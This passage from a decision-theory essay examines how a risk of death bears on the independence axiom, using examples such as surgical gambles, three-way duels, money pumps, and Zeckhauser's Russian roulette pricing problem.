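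Beckstead and Thomas have another argument against timidity, using prizes that are unlikely from the start. It begins with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing the raffle so that 99 wins in 100 save 10,000 lives and the other saves 999 seems to make it much better. A second change of the same kind raises the usual prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the other to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and the remaining wins save no one. If every change is an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first, so a timid theory that denies this must deny that at least one of the changes is an improvement.

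If the prizes are years of the agent's own life, the lexical agent accepts the first 999 changes, because even a bad win keeps her alive for at least one year. The last change replaces that single year with immediate death, and she rejects it whatever the other wins offer. Someone who thinks the last year of a life is worth about as much as any other would consider this change minor.

### What Epicurus might have meant

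Epicurus argued that "death is nothing to us". In *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, Voorhoeve (2018) explains that this seems to conflict with Epicurus's view that the good life is the pleasurable one, because if pleasure is good, death seems bad when it deprives us of enjoyable time. Voorhoeve defends an account of pleasure and of a complete life that is meant to remove the conflict.

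Giving death a utility of 0 doesn't capture Epicurus's claim that death doesn't count. If ten pleasant years have a utility of 10, dying now instead of living them lowers utility by 10, so death counts for a great deal. Zero is an ordinary utility, and independence holds.

In *Life and Death*, Binmore (2015) uses economic methods to defend some of Epicurus's views against the utilitarian approach common in welfare economics. Binmore proposes that Epicurus valued a life by its worst episode. On this view extra years can never improve a life, because they either contain a new worst episode or leave the old one in place. Dying early therefore never makes a life worse. It can even make a life better, if living on would bring a week worse than any before it, followed by thirty happy years.

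This view gives a value to every history, including those that end at once, rather than ignoring the outcomes in which one dies. An agent can therefore calculate expected values in the usual way and satisfy independence. Suppose the worst episode of the patient's life is already behind her. She is then indifferent between ten years for certain and the gamble on thirty, because neither more years nor death can change the value of her life. If she considered only the outcomes in which she survives, she would strongly prefer the gamble.

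### Judging options by what happens if one survives

An agent who looks only at survival works out the average payoff across the outcomes in which she lives:

V(L) = (sum of probability × payoff, over outcomes in which she lives) ÷ (probability that she lives)

Death has no payoff here, not even 0. Dividing by the probability of survival removes it from the calculation entirely.

A made-up case shows how this conflicts with independence. X gives her life with a payoff of 1 for certain. Y gives her a 10% chance of life with a payoff of 2, and otherwise death. Z gives her life with a payoff of 0 for certain. Here is how she values X and Y, alone and when each is mixed half and half with Z:

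| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 |
| Y | (0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.1 | 2 |
| X mixed with Z | (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 1 | 0.5 |
| Y mixed with Z | (0.05 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 0.55 | About 0.18 |

She prefers Y to X but prefers the mixture with X to the mixture with Y, so she violates independence. When she considers Y alone, only the payoff of 2 counts, even though she has just a 10% chance of getting it. In the mixture of Y and Z, 10/11 of her chance of survival comes from Z, and its payoff of 0 lowers the average.

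Her plan fails too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets Z or a choice between X and Y. Before the toss, she plans to choose X. If she gets the choice, Z is no longer possible, and she prefers Y. A naive chooser would therefore plan to survive with a payoff of 1 but end up taking a 90% risk of death. A sophisticated chooser would foresee this and give up 0.3 from her payoff in every outcome to have someone commit her to X before the toss, because 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 is better than 0.18.

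Like Siniscalchi's agent, she satisfies reduction and separability but gives up dynamic consistency.

The conflict can arise only if she might survive on the other branch, Z. If Z were certain death, mixing it with X would reduce the numerator and the denominator in the same proportion, and the value of X would stay at 1. This is why, under this rule, the patient would value the safe drug at 10 and the gamble at 30 both before and after the operation. She would keep to her plan only because she gave no weight to the possibility that the gamble would kill her.

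Under this rule, she would accept far worse gambles than that one. A gamble that gives her a one-in-a-billion chance of living with a payoff of 2, and otherwise kills her, still has a value of 2, so she would prefer it to a certain payoff of 1. In the devil's game, she would make every trade even if each one added only a minute to her life. The value of certain death is undefined, because the formula divides 0 by 0, so the rule can't rank it against either a good life or a terrible one.

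Conditioning on survival is reasonable when the options give the agent equal chances of surviving, but it goes wrong when those chances differ, as they do with the two drugs. Someone with no heirs who is choosing between two pension funds can reasonably ask only how much each would pay if she lives to retire. Neither fund affects her chance of living that long, so the denominator is the same for both, and dividing by it cannot change which fund is better. Independence also holds among options with equal chances of survival. A different proposal, for artificial agents, conditions on the length of the trajectory, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown.

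## Backward induction when one branch has no later choices

Once death has a utility, backward induction treats it like any other final outcome. The agent predicts her choice at each later choice node. No choice nodes follow her death, so she uses its utility directly. Before the operation, the patient from the first example only has to predict which drug she would take if she woke up.

Her plan can conflict with her later preferences only if she wakes up, since a dead agent reaches no more choice nodes. But the chance of dying can still cause the conflict, as it did when she planned to gamble and then wanted the safe drug once the danger had passed.

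### What heirs do

The patient may also care about choices other people make after she dies. Suppose she wants her son to keep the family house, and thinks there is a 70% chance he would sell it. If nothing she does affects his decision, she can treat it as a chance node. Dying in surgery then leads to a lottery with a 0.7 chance of "dead, house sold" and a 0.3 chance of "dead, house kept".

If her will can influence him, she has to treat him as another player. She might leave him an allowance that stops if he sells. She can still use backward induction, although he makes the last choice. She predicts his choice from his preferences to find out whether the allowance would work, and then decides what to write.

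She is dynamically inconsistent if she plans to gamble and then takes the safe drug, because she has ranked the same two drugs in opposite ways. Her son selling the house she wanted kept is a disagreement between two people, not dynamic inconsistency. She might pay a lawyer to put the house in a trust so that he can't sell it, much as the sophisticated patient accepts a week of nausea so that she can't choose the safe drug. But paying the legal fees wouldn't be evidence that anything is wrong with her preferences.

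### When life and death are the only outcomes

Suppose an agent considers all outcomes in which she lives equally good and all outcomes in which she dies equally bad. If she satisfies reduction, only a lottery's overall probability of survival matters to her. Call this probability x for lottery X, y for Y and z for Z, and suppose she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability.

If we mix X and Y with Z in the same proportion p, her chances of survival are:

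- X mixed with Z: px + (1 − p)z
- Y mixed with Z: py + (1 − p)z

The difference is p(x − y). For positive p, this has the same sign as x − y, so she prefers the first mixture exactly when she prefers X to Y, as independence requires. Our only assumption about her attitude to risk is that she prefers a higher chance of survival.

The result holds even for agents who weight probabilities in unusual ways. Siniscalchi's agent, who squares the probability of getting at least a given prize, gives X a score of x². Since x² is larger than y² whenever x is larger than y, this agent makes the same choices as one who maximises expected utility.

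The proof needs reduction of compound lotteries. Someone who prefers one 19% risk of death to two successive 10% risks cares about something other than her overall chance of survival, which is 81% either way.

An agent who satisfies reduction and prefers better odds of survival can violate independence only if there is a third outcome that she values differently from the other two. The patient's three outcomes are death, ten years of life and thirty years of life. The third outcome could also be death with money for her heirs.

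Under Siniscalchi's way of weighting probabilities, a third outcome can lead a patient to abandon her plan. In this example, she gives death a utility of 0, ten years 1 and thirty years 5. She has an 80% chance of needing no treatment and living ten years. Otherwise, she chooses between the safe drug and the gamble. At the start, planning to take the safe drug scores 1 because it guarantees her ten years. Planning to gamble gives her a 0.9 chance of at least ten years and a 0.1 chance of thirty, which scores 0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 4 = 0.85, so she plans to take the safe drug. If she turns out to need treatment, the safe drug still scores 1, but the gamble now scores (1/2)² × 5 = 1.25, so she gambles. If she valued thirty years no more than ten, she would choose the safe drug both times.

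### A duel with three players

When players can kill one another, each death changes the choices that remain. In a truel, three people take turns shooting until one is left. Ferguson writes in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* that people customarily describe the players as shooting at each other's balloons, because Kinnaird presented the problem that way in a 1946 puzzle book.

In *Quantum two and three person duels*, Flitney and Abbott review the ordinary truel before introducing a quantum version. In their example, Alice hits her target with probability 1/3, Bob with probability 2/3, and Charles always. They fire in that order, have unlimited ammunition, and may fire in the air. A sole survivor gets a utility of 1 and anyone who dies gets 0. Since the shooting continues until one player is left, these are the only two outcomes for each player, and independence holds automatically.

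We start with the duels that follow once someone has died. Let f be the chance that the player who shoots first wins, where x is that player's accuracy and y is the opponent's. Ferguson derives it from the equation

f = x + (1 − x)(1 − y)f

Suppose two players take turns shooting, and the first hits with probability x and the second with probability y. The first player can win only by hitting at once or, if both miss, by winning the same duel from the start. The first player's probability of winning, f, therefore satisfies f = x + (1 − x)(1 − y)f, which gives f = x/(x + y − xy). The equation is needed because a duel with unlimited ammunition has no last shot from which to work backwards.

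If Alice shoots first against Bob, she wins with probability 3/7. If Bob shoots first, he wins with probability 6/7, which leaves her 1/7. Against Charles, she has a 1/3 chance if she shoots first and no chance if he does.

While all three are alive, Bob and Charles aim at each other. If Bob killed Alice, Charles would kill him on the next turn. Charles would rather face Alice than Bob, because the remaining opponent shoots first and Alice is more likely to miss.

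Suppose Alice fires her first shot in the air. Bob then kills Charles with probability 2/3, and she starts a duel with Bob. Otherwise Charles kills Bob, and she has one shot at Charles. Her chance of survival is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

If she aims at someone and misses, she is in the same position as if she had fired in the air. So we only need to work out what happens if she hits:

| Alice's first shot | Chance of survival after a hit | Chance of survival after a miss | Overall |
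|---|---|---|---|
| In the air | – | 25/63 | 25/63 ≈ 39.7% |
| At Charles | 1/7 | 25/63 | 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189 ≈ 31.2% |
| At Bob | 0 | 25/63 | 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189 ≈ 26.5% |

Alice should fire in the air. Killing Charles would remove her most dangerous rival, but Bob shoots next and, with Charles dead, would aim at her instead. Alice is the worst shot but the most likely to survive. Futility Closet (2010), which takes the puzzle from a 1971 book by David Silverman, gives Bob an 8/21 chance of surviving and Charles, the best shot, a 2/9 chance.

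This depends on how accurately the players shoot. If Alice hit one time in five and Bob three times in ten, she should aim at Charles, because killing him would leave her with a 32% chance of beating Bob, while firing in the air would give her only a 28% chance of winning. *Distribution of winners in truel games* gives a general formula for when the weakest player should fire in the air.

Alice's best choice also depends on the firing order. If chance decides who shoots next, holding fire no longer guarantees her the first shot in the duel that follows, so she aims at the more accurate opponent. She can still be the most likely to survive. In an example from Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, players who hit 100%, 80% and 50% of the time survive with probabilities of 29%, 35% and 36%.

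D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams's survey "The Truel" (1997), quoted in Math Tourist's *Truel in the Sun* (2020), concludes that a small change in the rules, such as the number of rounds, can make a big difference to the best way to play. Suppose that none of the three players ever misses. With unlimited rounds, no one wants to kill first, because the remaining rival would shoot back, so all three can survive. With a fixed number of rounds, whoever shoots last can do so without fear of retaliation, so the others have to act before then. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) reports that if players take turns for a fixed number of rounds (two or more), exactly one survives, and all the killing happens in the first two rounds.

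Unlike Alice, the players in Bossert and colleagues' model care what happens after they die. Each puts their own survival first, then wants as few rivals as possible to survive, and dislikes one rival more than the other. In a single round where the second and third players both dislike the first player more, the first player will die whatever he does. If he fires in the air, the second player will also hold fire and the third will kill him. If he kills one rival, the other will kill him. So he uses his only shot on the rival he dislikes more. If he cared only about his own survival, he would be indifferent about where to aim.

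Backward induction doesn't always single out one way to play. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium in which the two better shooters sometimes hold their fire to force the weakest to shoot, and the best shooter is the most likely to survive. This equilibrium exists for a particular firing order in which both better shooters act before the weakest. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the two better shooters fire at each other. Which equilibrium the players follow depends on how they expect one another to respond to earlier shots.

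### Binmore's objection

To decide against shooting at Bob, Alice has to predict what would happen if she did. But a rational Alice won't shoot at him, so she is predicting how people would behave after a move no rational player would make. In 1987 Binmore argued that this is a weakness in backward induction. If a player did make an irrational move, the others would have reason to doubt that she would be rational later, and might change their own plans. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, Binmore restates the claim that rational players would not necessarily keep using their backward-induction strategies after a deviation. The objection also matters outside games, because money pumps and some theorems about artificial agents assume backward induction.

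The truel holds up fairly well against the objection, because neither Bob nor Charles needs to trust Alice's judgement to know what to do. If Alice killed Bob, Charles might think her a fool, but he would still shoot her, because she would be his only rival. If she shot at Bob and missed, Bob would still aim at Charles, who would otherwise kill him on the next turn.

In other games the players do need that trust, and game theorists disagree about whether they may assume it. Aumann proved that players will follow backward induction if it is common knowledge that each of them would be rational at every node, including nodes that no one reaches. Robert Stalnaker proved that they need not follow it. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) shows that both results can be true, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if the player were to reach this node" differently. The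 result depends on whether we hold the players' beliefs about one another fixed when we imagine them at the node, or allow that getting there would change those beliefs.

Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, find that backward induction requires each player to know that the players are rational at later nodes, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. A past mistake is therefore not a problem in itself, but Binmore worries that it is a reason to expect later ones.

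### One agent and her own mistakes

A single agent has no other players to distrust, but she might distrust her own later choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, add that an irrational choice might become a bad habit.

The objection applies only to nodes that the patient could not reach without choosing irrationally. She survived surgery by luck, which is not evidence of irrationality, so the objection gives her no reason to distrust herself when she wakes up.

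The surgeon's offer to give her the gamble drug while she is unconscious creates such a node. The sophisticated patient accepts, despite the week of nausea, because she predicts that she would otherwise wake up and take the safe drug. But if accepting is the rational choice, only an irrational patient would wake up with a choice of drugs. Perhaps that patient would ignore her preferences and take the gamble. In that case, declining would get her the gamble without the nausea, so she should decline.

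Gustafsson and Rabinowicz have a reply that works here:

1. Suppose that declining is rational.
2. Then she can wake up with a choice of drugs without having done anything irrational, so she would still be rational and would take the safe drug.
3. She can foresee this before the operation, so she knows that declining will get her the safe drug if she survives.
4. She prefers the gamble with nausea, so declining is not rational after all.

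The argument requires her to stay rational, and to trust herself to stay rational, only as long as she has made no irrational choices, so it doesn't matter what she would do after a mistake. It also assumes separability, because it assumes that she will choose between the drugs by the preferences she has when she wakes up. A resolute chooser would reject that assumption at step 2.

The reply works because no further choices follow the ones that backward induction recommends. The patient has no more choices to make if she accepts the offer, or if she wakes up and takes the safe drug. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such decision problems BI-terminating, where BI stands for backward induction.

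An older money pump lacks this feature. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. An exploiter offers her up to three trades, and repeats any offer that she refuses. Backward induction implies that she should accept all three, so she ends up paying for the A she already had. Gustafsson shows how this argument can fail if she predicts that she will make mistakes later. Suppose she expects to end up with C if she accepts the first trade and B if she refuses it. She prefers B, so she should refuse. Accepting would be irrational, so the mistakes she predicted come only after an irrational choice. Assuming that she stays rational until she makes such a choice doesn't rule them out.

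Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by ending the trading as soon as she accepts an offer. The exploiter first offers to let her keep A for a small sum. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses again, he offers C for A. She would accept C at the end, so she would accept B before that. She would rather pay a little for A than get B, so she pays at once.

A risk of death doesn't make a choice final, because the agent will have to choose again if she survives. A patient who agrees to the operation, for example, may wake up and have to choose a drug. But if she would certainly die this week without the operation, she should have it whichever drug she would take afterwards. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz accept arguments of this form even when a problem is not BI-terminating.

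But suppose she could live for two more years without the operation, and fears that if she survived it she would refuse both drugs and die. If she is right to expect this, agreeing to the operation is irrational, so the mistake she fears would come only after an irrational choice. To rule out that mistake, we have to assume that she would make a rational choice even after an irrational one. This assumption seems modest for one decision between two drugs, but it is harder to accept when an agent faces a long series of risks and has to choose again each time she survives.

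## The Russian roulette problem

A risk of death can raise a problem for independence even when the agent makes only one choice. Suppose kidnappers force a woman to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. They will spin the cylinder, point the gun at her head and pull the trigger once. Before they do, they offer to sell her some of the bullets. The economist Richard Zeckhauser's problem asks her for two prices:

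- The gun holds two bullets. What is the most she would pay to remove both?
- The gun holds four bullets. What is the most she would pay to remove one?

Landsburg (2011) says in *Another Rationality Test* that almost everybody would pay more in the first case. He gave that answer himself, but he cites no survey. He argues that a rational person would pay the same amount in both cases, provided she has no heirs she cares about, so that money is worth nothing to her once she is dead.

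### Why the prices are equal

Let W be her wealth and u(w) the utility of living with wealth w. Death has a utility of 0, however much money she leaves behind.

If she pays x to remove both of two bullets, she is certain to live with W − x. If she keeps her money, she has a 4/6 chance of living with W. The highest price she would pay makes these equally good:

u(W − x) = (2/3)u(W)

If she pays y to remove one of four bullets, she has a 3/6 chance of living with W − y. If she keeps her money, she has a 2/6 chance of living with W. So her highest price satisfies

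(1/2)u(W − y) = (1/3)u(W)

Doubling both sides gives u(W − y) = (2/3)u(W), which is the first equation again. Since she always prefers more money if she lives, x and y must be equal.

For example, suppose she has $900,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. Two-thirds of √900,000 is √400,000, so she would pay $500,000 in each case.

The square root makes living with no money exactly as bad as death, which few people would accept. Some commenters on Landsburg's post would hand over everything they had in both cases, so their two prices are also equal, but only because they run out of money. We could get a more informative answer by asking instead how many hours of pain she would agree to endure if she survived.

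What matters in these equations is the proportion by which her chance of survival rises. Here are the prices for the woman with square-root utility:

| Bullets removed | Chance of survival | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Two of two | From 2/3 to 1 | $500,000 |
| One of four | From 1/3 to 1/2 | $500,000 |
| Three of three | From 1/2 to 1 | $675,000 |
| One of five | From 1/6 to 1/3 | $675,000 |
| One of one | From 5/6 to 1 | $275,000 |
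| One of six | From 0 to 1/6 | $900,000 |

The last row is the easiest to accept. With six bullets she is certain to die, so she loses nothing by offering all her money for a one-in-six chance of survival. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) observe in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* that someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure.

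The row for one bullet of one belongs to a different problem, which is easy to confuse with Zeckhauser's. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky compared removing the only bullet with removing one of four. Pratt and Zeckhauser report that people see more value in removing the only bullet. Under expected utility theory, the prices in this version should differ, but in the opposite order. She should pay $500,000 to remove one of four and $275,000 to remove the only bullet.

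### Where independence comes in

With two bullets in the gun, she is choosing between these lotteries:

- X: living for certain with W − x.
- Y: a 2/3 chance of living with W, and otherwise death.

Adding a 1/2 chance of death to each option turns X into a 1/2 chance of living with W − x, and Y into a 1/3 chance of living with W. These are her options when the gun holds four bullets and the kidnappers offer to remove one for x. Under Independence, adding the same chance of death to both options cannot reverse her preference. If she would pay $600,000 to remove both bullets when there are two, she must also be willing to pay that much to remove one when there are four.

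Someone who refuses the second offer is in the same position as the patient who planned before her operation to gamble but wanted the safe drug afterward. Landsburg agrees that the case involves the same principle as Allais's examples.

He also gives an argument in stages, which draws on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It asks for the highest price in four situations:

- A: The woman faces a six-chamber gun with two bullets, and can remove both.
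- B: She faces a three-chamber gun with one bullet, and can remove it.
- C: She has a 50% chance of immediate execution. Otherwise she faces the gun in B, and can remove the bullet.
- D: She faces a six-chamber gun with four bullets, and can remove one.

A and B should have the same price because in both she pays to escape a 1/3 chance of death. C and D should have the same price because the three bullets she can't pay to remove in D pose the same risk as the execution in C. Half the time, one of them kills her. Otherwise, the hammer falls on one of the other three chambers, one of which holds the bullet she could have paid to remove.

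The remaining step is from B to C. If the kidnappers execute her, it makes no difference whether she promised to pay. If they don't, she is in situation B. Landsburg compares this with asking someone what he would pay for a Rolls-Royce, then asking what he would pay for it if he survived the morning.

The step combines two of the conditions from the first section. Separability requires that once she has escaped execution, she pay what she would have paid in B. Dynamic consistency requires that the price she plans in advance be the price she would pay then. The other steps need only reduction, because they replace one way of producing a risk with another that has the same overall probabilities.

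A commenter objected that the reasoning that gives B and C the same price would also give that price to a case in which the woman has a 50% chance of going free instead of a 50% chance of execution. Landsburg replied that her decision still matters if she goes free, because she would rather be rich than poor. With square-root utility, she would pay only $275,000 in this case, compared with $500,000 in B.

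Independence doesn't require these prices to match, because it applies only when we mix both options with the same outcome, and going free with $400,000 is a different outcome from going free with $900,000. Dying with either amount counts as the same outcome only because we assumed that she doesn't care what happens to her money after her death.

### When money still matters after death

Suppose she has a daughter who will inherit whatever is left. If she pays to remove both of two bullets, she will live, so her daughter won't inherit a reduced sum that day. If she pays to remove one of four bullets, she still has a 1/2 chance of dying, and if she does, her daughter will inherit less.

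She should therefore pay less to remove one of four bullets than to remove both of two. Suppose she is offered the removal of one of four bullets at the price that would leave her indifferent about removing both of two. Paying is now mixed with "dead after paying", and refusing is mixed with "dead without paying". She prefers the second outcome because it leaves her daughter more money, so she refuses the offer without violating any axiom.

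How much less she should pay depends on how much she values money that goes to her daughter. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each dollar she has while alive is worth 1 to her, and that being alive is worth another 450,000. She still has $900,000:

| Value of a dollar left to her daughter | Two of two | One of four | One of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $450,000 | $450,000 | $225,000 |
| 1/2 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
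| 1 | $150,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

All the prices fall as she cares more about the inheritance, because dying with her money unspent is then less of a loss.

The last two columns show what Pratt and Zeckhauser call the dead-anyway effect. Removing one of four bullets and removing the only bullet both cut her risk of death by 1/6. But someone who starts with a high risk may well die even after paying, and a dollar is usually worth less to her if she is dead. Giving up a dollar therefore lowers her expected utility less, so she will pay more for the same reduction in risk. In the middle row, she pays $200,000 to remove one of four bullets but $150,000 to remove the only bullet.

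This is consistent with the argument that a mother should pay less when the gun holds four bullets, because that argument compares removing one bullet of four with removing both of two. Removing one of four reduces her risk by half as much. It also leaves her with an even chance of surviving. A dollar she spends would have been worth 1 to her if she lives and 1/2 if she dies, so on average she gives up 3/4 per dollar, compared with 1 when she removes both of two and is sure to live. The most she should pay to remove one of four is therefore 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3 of what she should pay to remove both of two.

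If she doesn't care about the inheritance at all, losing a dollar matters only half as much to her on average, which exactly offsets getting half as much safety, so the two prices in the top row are equal. In the bottom row, losing a dollar matters just as much to her whether she lives or dies, so there is no dead-anyway effect.

One commenter on Landsburg's post calculated that he should pay twice as much to remove two bullets of two as to remove one of four. He had subtracted the price from the value of the whole gamble, which counts the money as a loss even if he dies. Landsburg pointed out the error, since the puzzle assumes that he doesn't care about money once he is dead. But the calculation would have been right for the woman in the bottom row.

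Money can even matter more after death, as in Pratt and Zeckhauser's example of a breadwinner whose death would deprive the family of the breadwinner's income. Such a person should pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, which is the usual answer to Kahneman and Tversky's question. So people who answer that way are making a mistake only if money would be worth less to them dead than alive.

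The table leaves out a second effect, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the high-payment effect. The more someone has already paid, the more it hurts to give up another dollar. They suggest that people living near a toxic waste dump might together pay $1 million to remove a risk of a tenth of an expected death, while a single person who bore that whole risk would be unlikely to pay that much.

Their example is a person with a wealth of 50, whose utility is 10 + 5 ln(w) alive and ln(w) dead. This person would pay 15.7 to reduce a 25% risk of death to 18.75%. In Russian roulette, they would pay about 41 to remove two of two bullets, 38 to remove one of four, and 29 to remove the only one. The order is the same as in the middle row of the table, but the first two prices are much closer together than in that row, because at those prices the person is giving up most of what they own.

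### Accepting the equal prices

Landsburg is mostly inclined to accept that his first answer was a mistake, and hopes that thinking about it will help him make better decisions elsewhere. Jeffrey also accepted the equal prices, and blamed the usual answer on a failure of nerve rather than intellect.

A more charitable explanation may be that people asked about prices answer the easier question of which change is better. Removing two of two bullets is the greater benefit. If the kidnappers offered the woman either change for free, with each gun loaded as before, removing two of two would raise her expected utility by a third of u(W), and the other change would raise it by only a sixth. The prices are equal because each dollar she pays also lowers her expected utility by twice as much when paying makes her certain to live.

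This difference matters when someone else pays. Suppose a government can help one of two groups of 600 captives. It can remove both bullets from each two-bullet gun in the first group, which saves 200 lives on average, or one bullet from each four-bullet gun in the second, which saves 100. If it considered only what the captives would pay, it would have no reason to choose the first group. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that governments should correct for the dead-anyway effect, because the money they spend comes from everyone.

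People may also answer as they would for an ordinary loss. Another of Landsburg's commenters imagined pointing the gun at his foot, and said he would definitely pay more to remove both bullets from a gun holding two. That is reasonable, because he would still value his money after being shot in the foot.

The difference is easier to see in a game show where a contestant will open one of six boxes. Four contain $900,000 each and two are empty. She can promise part of her winnings to have $900,000 put in each empty box. If she cares only about expected money, she will promise up to $300,000, because that leaves her $600,000 for certain, which is the expected value of a 2/3 chance of $900,000.

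If four boxes are empty and she can have one of them filled, she will again promise up to $300,000 of the prize, because a 1/2 chance of $600,000 is worth the same as a 1/3 chance of $900,000. But if she has to pay from her savings whether she wins or not, her limit is $300,000 in the earlier case and $150,000 in this one. The roulette problem resembles the version in which she pays only if she wins, because if she dies with no heirs, the money she paid makes no difference to her.

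Someone who gives unequal prices because she imagines paying from her savings should change her answer once she sees this. But these explanations don't show that everyone who gives the usual answer is confused. Someone could have no heirs, understand that she will pay only if she lives, and still think complete safety is worth something extra.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

She could say that the derivation left out something she cares about. It treats "alive with $400,000" as one outcome, whether she removed every bullet or survived a loaded gun. If the difference matters to her, these are two final outcomes.

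Suppose the player values being alive 25% more if she has never faced a loaded gun. With square-root utility, she will pay up to $644,000 to remove both bullets from a gun that holds two. She will still pay only $500,000 to remove one bullet of four, because she then faces a loaded gun whether she pays or not. She can therefore pay more to remove the two bullets, as most people say they would, and still maximise expected utility.

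The argument from independence no longer applies to her. It mixed the outcome of removing both bullets with an equal chance of death. With the finer descriptions, this gives a 1/2 chance of death and a 1/2 chance of being alive without ever having faced a loaded gun. The four-bullet game can't produce that lottery, because everyone who survives it has faced a loaded gun. Independence still applies to the lottery, but it no longer implies anything about what she should pay in the game. The theory requires her to rank this lottery even though it cannot happen, as with Savage's impossible acts.

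But people may instead want to avoid the fear. To test this, we could sedate the woman as soon as she has named her price, and wake her afterwards without telling her how many bullets were in the gun. If she would still pay more to remove two of two bullets, she isn't paying for peace of mind. She would have to care about having been in danger even though she felt nothing and will never know.

Including outcomes that seem relevant can have the wrong effect. People often value life more after a narrow escape, so we might give a higher utility to surviving a more heavily loaded gun. Suppose that each bullet in the gun she survives raises the value of her life afterwards by 10% of what it would have been without the danger. Her price for removing two of two bullets then falls to $324,000, because removing them deprives her of this extra appreciation. Her price for removing one of four falls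 only to about $436,000, because surviving three bullets is almost as good for her as surviving four. She now pays more to remove one of four than two of two. For her to pay more to remove two of two, her appreciation of life would have to increase by a greater proportion between three bullets and four than between none and two.

Regret is another possible explanation. If she refuses to buy the two bullets and dies, she will have died because she wouldn't pay, whereas if she refuses to buy one of four and dies, she would probably have died anyway. She won't feel regret once she is dead, but she may still think dying to save money is a worse way to die, just as someone might rather die through another person's fault than their own.

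Surprisingly, this doesn't separate the prices either. Suppose every death that she could have prevented by paying is worse than other deaths by an amount d. When the gun holds two bullets, refusing carries a 1/3 chance of such a death:

u(W − x) = (2/3)u(W) − (1/3)d

When it holds four, only the bullet for sale can cause such a death, and the chance of that is 1/6:

(1/2)u(W − y) = (1/3)u(W) − (1/6)d

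Doubling the second equation gives the first. The regret makes her willing to pay more, but the same amount in both cases. To pay more for two of two, she has to mind a preventable death less when no one will know she could have prevented it. The kidnappers could test this by painting the bullet for sale red, so that everyone would know whether that bullet had killed her. If the paint changed how much she would pay, she would be worried about what people will say rather than about dying.

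She might instead value the chance of survival itself. A patient who loses a fair draw for a kidney may feel better treated than one who was never entered, although neither gets the kidney. Similarly, the woman might count her chance of living as part of each outcome, and think that raising that chance from 2/3 to 1 is more than twice as valuable as raising it from 1/3 to 1/2.

This gives her the usual answer, but it changes what independence requires. Knowing the chances of life, death and money in two lotteries is no longer enough to determine which she should prefer, because those chances have become part of the prizes. She can satisfy the axiom for these richer prizes while violating it for the ordinary ones in the table. If the order in which the kidnappers produce the risk also matters to her, she gives up reduction as well.

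All these replies risk making independence too easy to satisfy. Whenever someone's choices violate the axiom, we can remove the violation by splitting an outcome in two. Splitting an outcome is more convincing when the person cares about the difference in other situations too. A woman who pays extra for complete safety whenever she can get it may well value never having been in danger. If she pays extra only when asked about Russian roulette, splitting the outcome just redescribes her choice.

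### Rejecting independence

She could also keep the simple outcomes and reject independence. But not every way of violating the axiom leads to the usual answer. Siniscalchi's agent, who squares probabilities, violates it in Allais's example. In the roulette problem, this agent will pay x for two of two when

u(W − x) = (2/3)²u(W) = (4/9)u(W)

and y for one of four when

(1/2)²u(W − y) = (1/3)²u(W)

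Multiplying the second equation by 4 gives u(W − y) = (4/9)u(W), so the prices are equal again. With square-root utility, both are about $722,000. Squaring makes the agent more cautious, but the prices stay equal because equal proportions have equal squares.

The usual answer requires giving more weight to the step to certainty. Suppose the woman replaces each probability of survival p with the weight p/(2 − p). Certain survival keeps a weight of 1, while chances of 2/3, 1/2, and 1/3 get weights of 1/2, 1/3, and 1/5. Removing two of two bullets then doubles the weight of survival, while removing one of four raises it by a factor of 5/3. If she has $900,000 and square-root utility, she will pay up to $675,000 for the first removal and $576,000 for the second.

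Even she doesn't give the usual answer to Kahneman and Tversky's question. She assigns a 5/6 chance of survival a weight of 5/7, so she will pay about $441,000 to remove the only bullet, less than the $576,000 she will pay to remove one of four. To give the usual answer to both questions without caring about heirs, she would have to weight certain survival much more heavily relative to a 5/6 chance.

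Suppose the kidnappers put her in situation C and offer to remove the bullet for $600,000. Before they decide whether to execute her, she plans to refuse, because survival is far from certain either way. If they spare her, removing the bullet would guarantee her survival, and she would pay up to $675,000 for that, so she accepts. Like the patient after her operation, she changes her mind once she has escaped the first danger. Whether a trader could exploit this change is a separate question.

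She could avoid it by giving up reduction instead. She would then plan to pay $675,000 in C, but still offer only $576,000 in D, where the gun holds the same bullet and three others that she can't buy. It is hard to see why she should care whether the kidnappers decide her fate with a coin and a three-chamber gun or with one six-chamber gun, when every outcome has the same probability either way.

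If she gives up separability, she can name a price of $576,000 in both C and D and keep to it after the kidnappers spare her. But then she will refuse to pay $600,000 to remove the last bullet from a three-chamber gun, and she would say she is refusing because she has just escaped an execution. Someone else with the same wealth and the same wish to live, who had faced only that gun, would pay the $600,000.

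## Whether an agent who violates independence can be exploited when it may die

A woman who plans to refuse an offer and later accepts it hasn't necessarily acted foolishly. An argument for independence based on her change of mind has to show that the change leaves her worse off. Rabinowicz (1997), in *Wise Choice on Dynamic Decision-Making Without Independence*, calls this kind of argument pragmatic.

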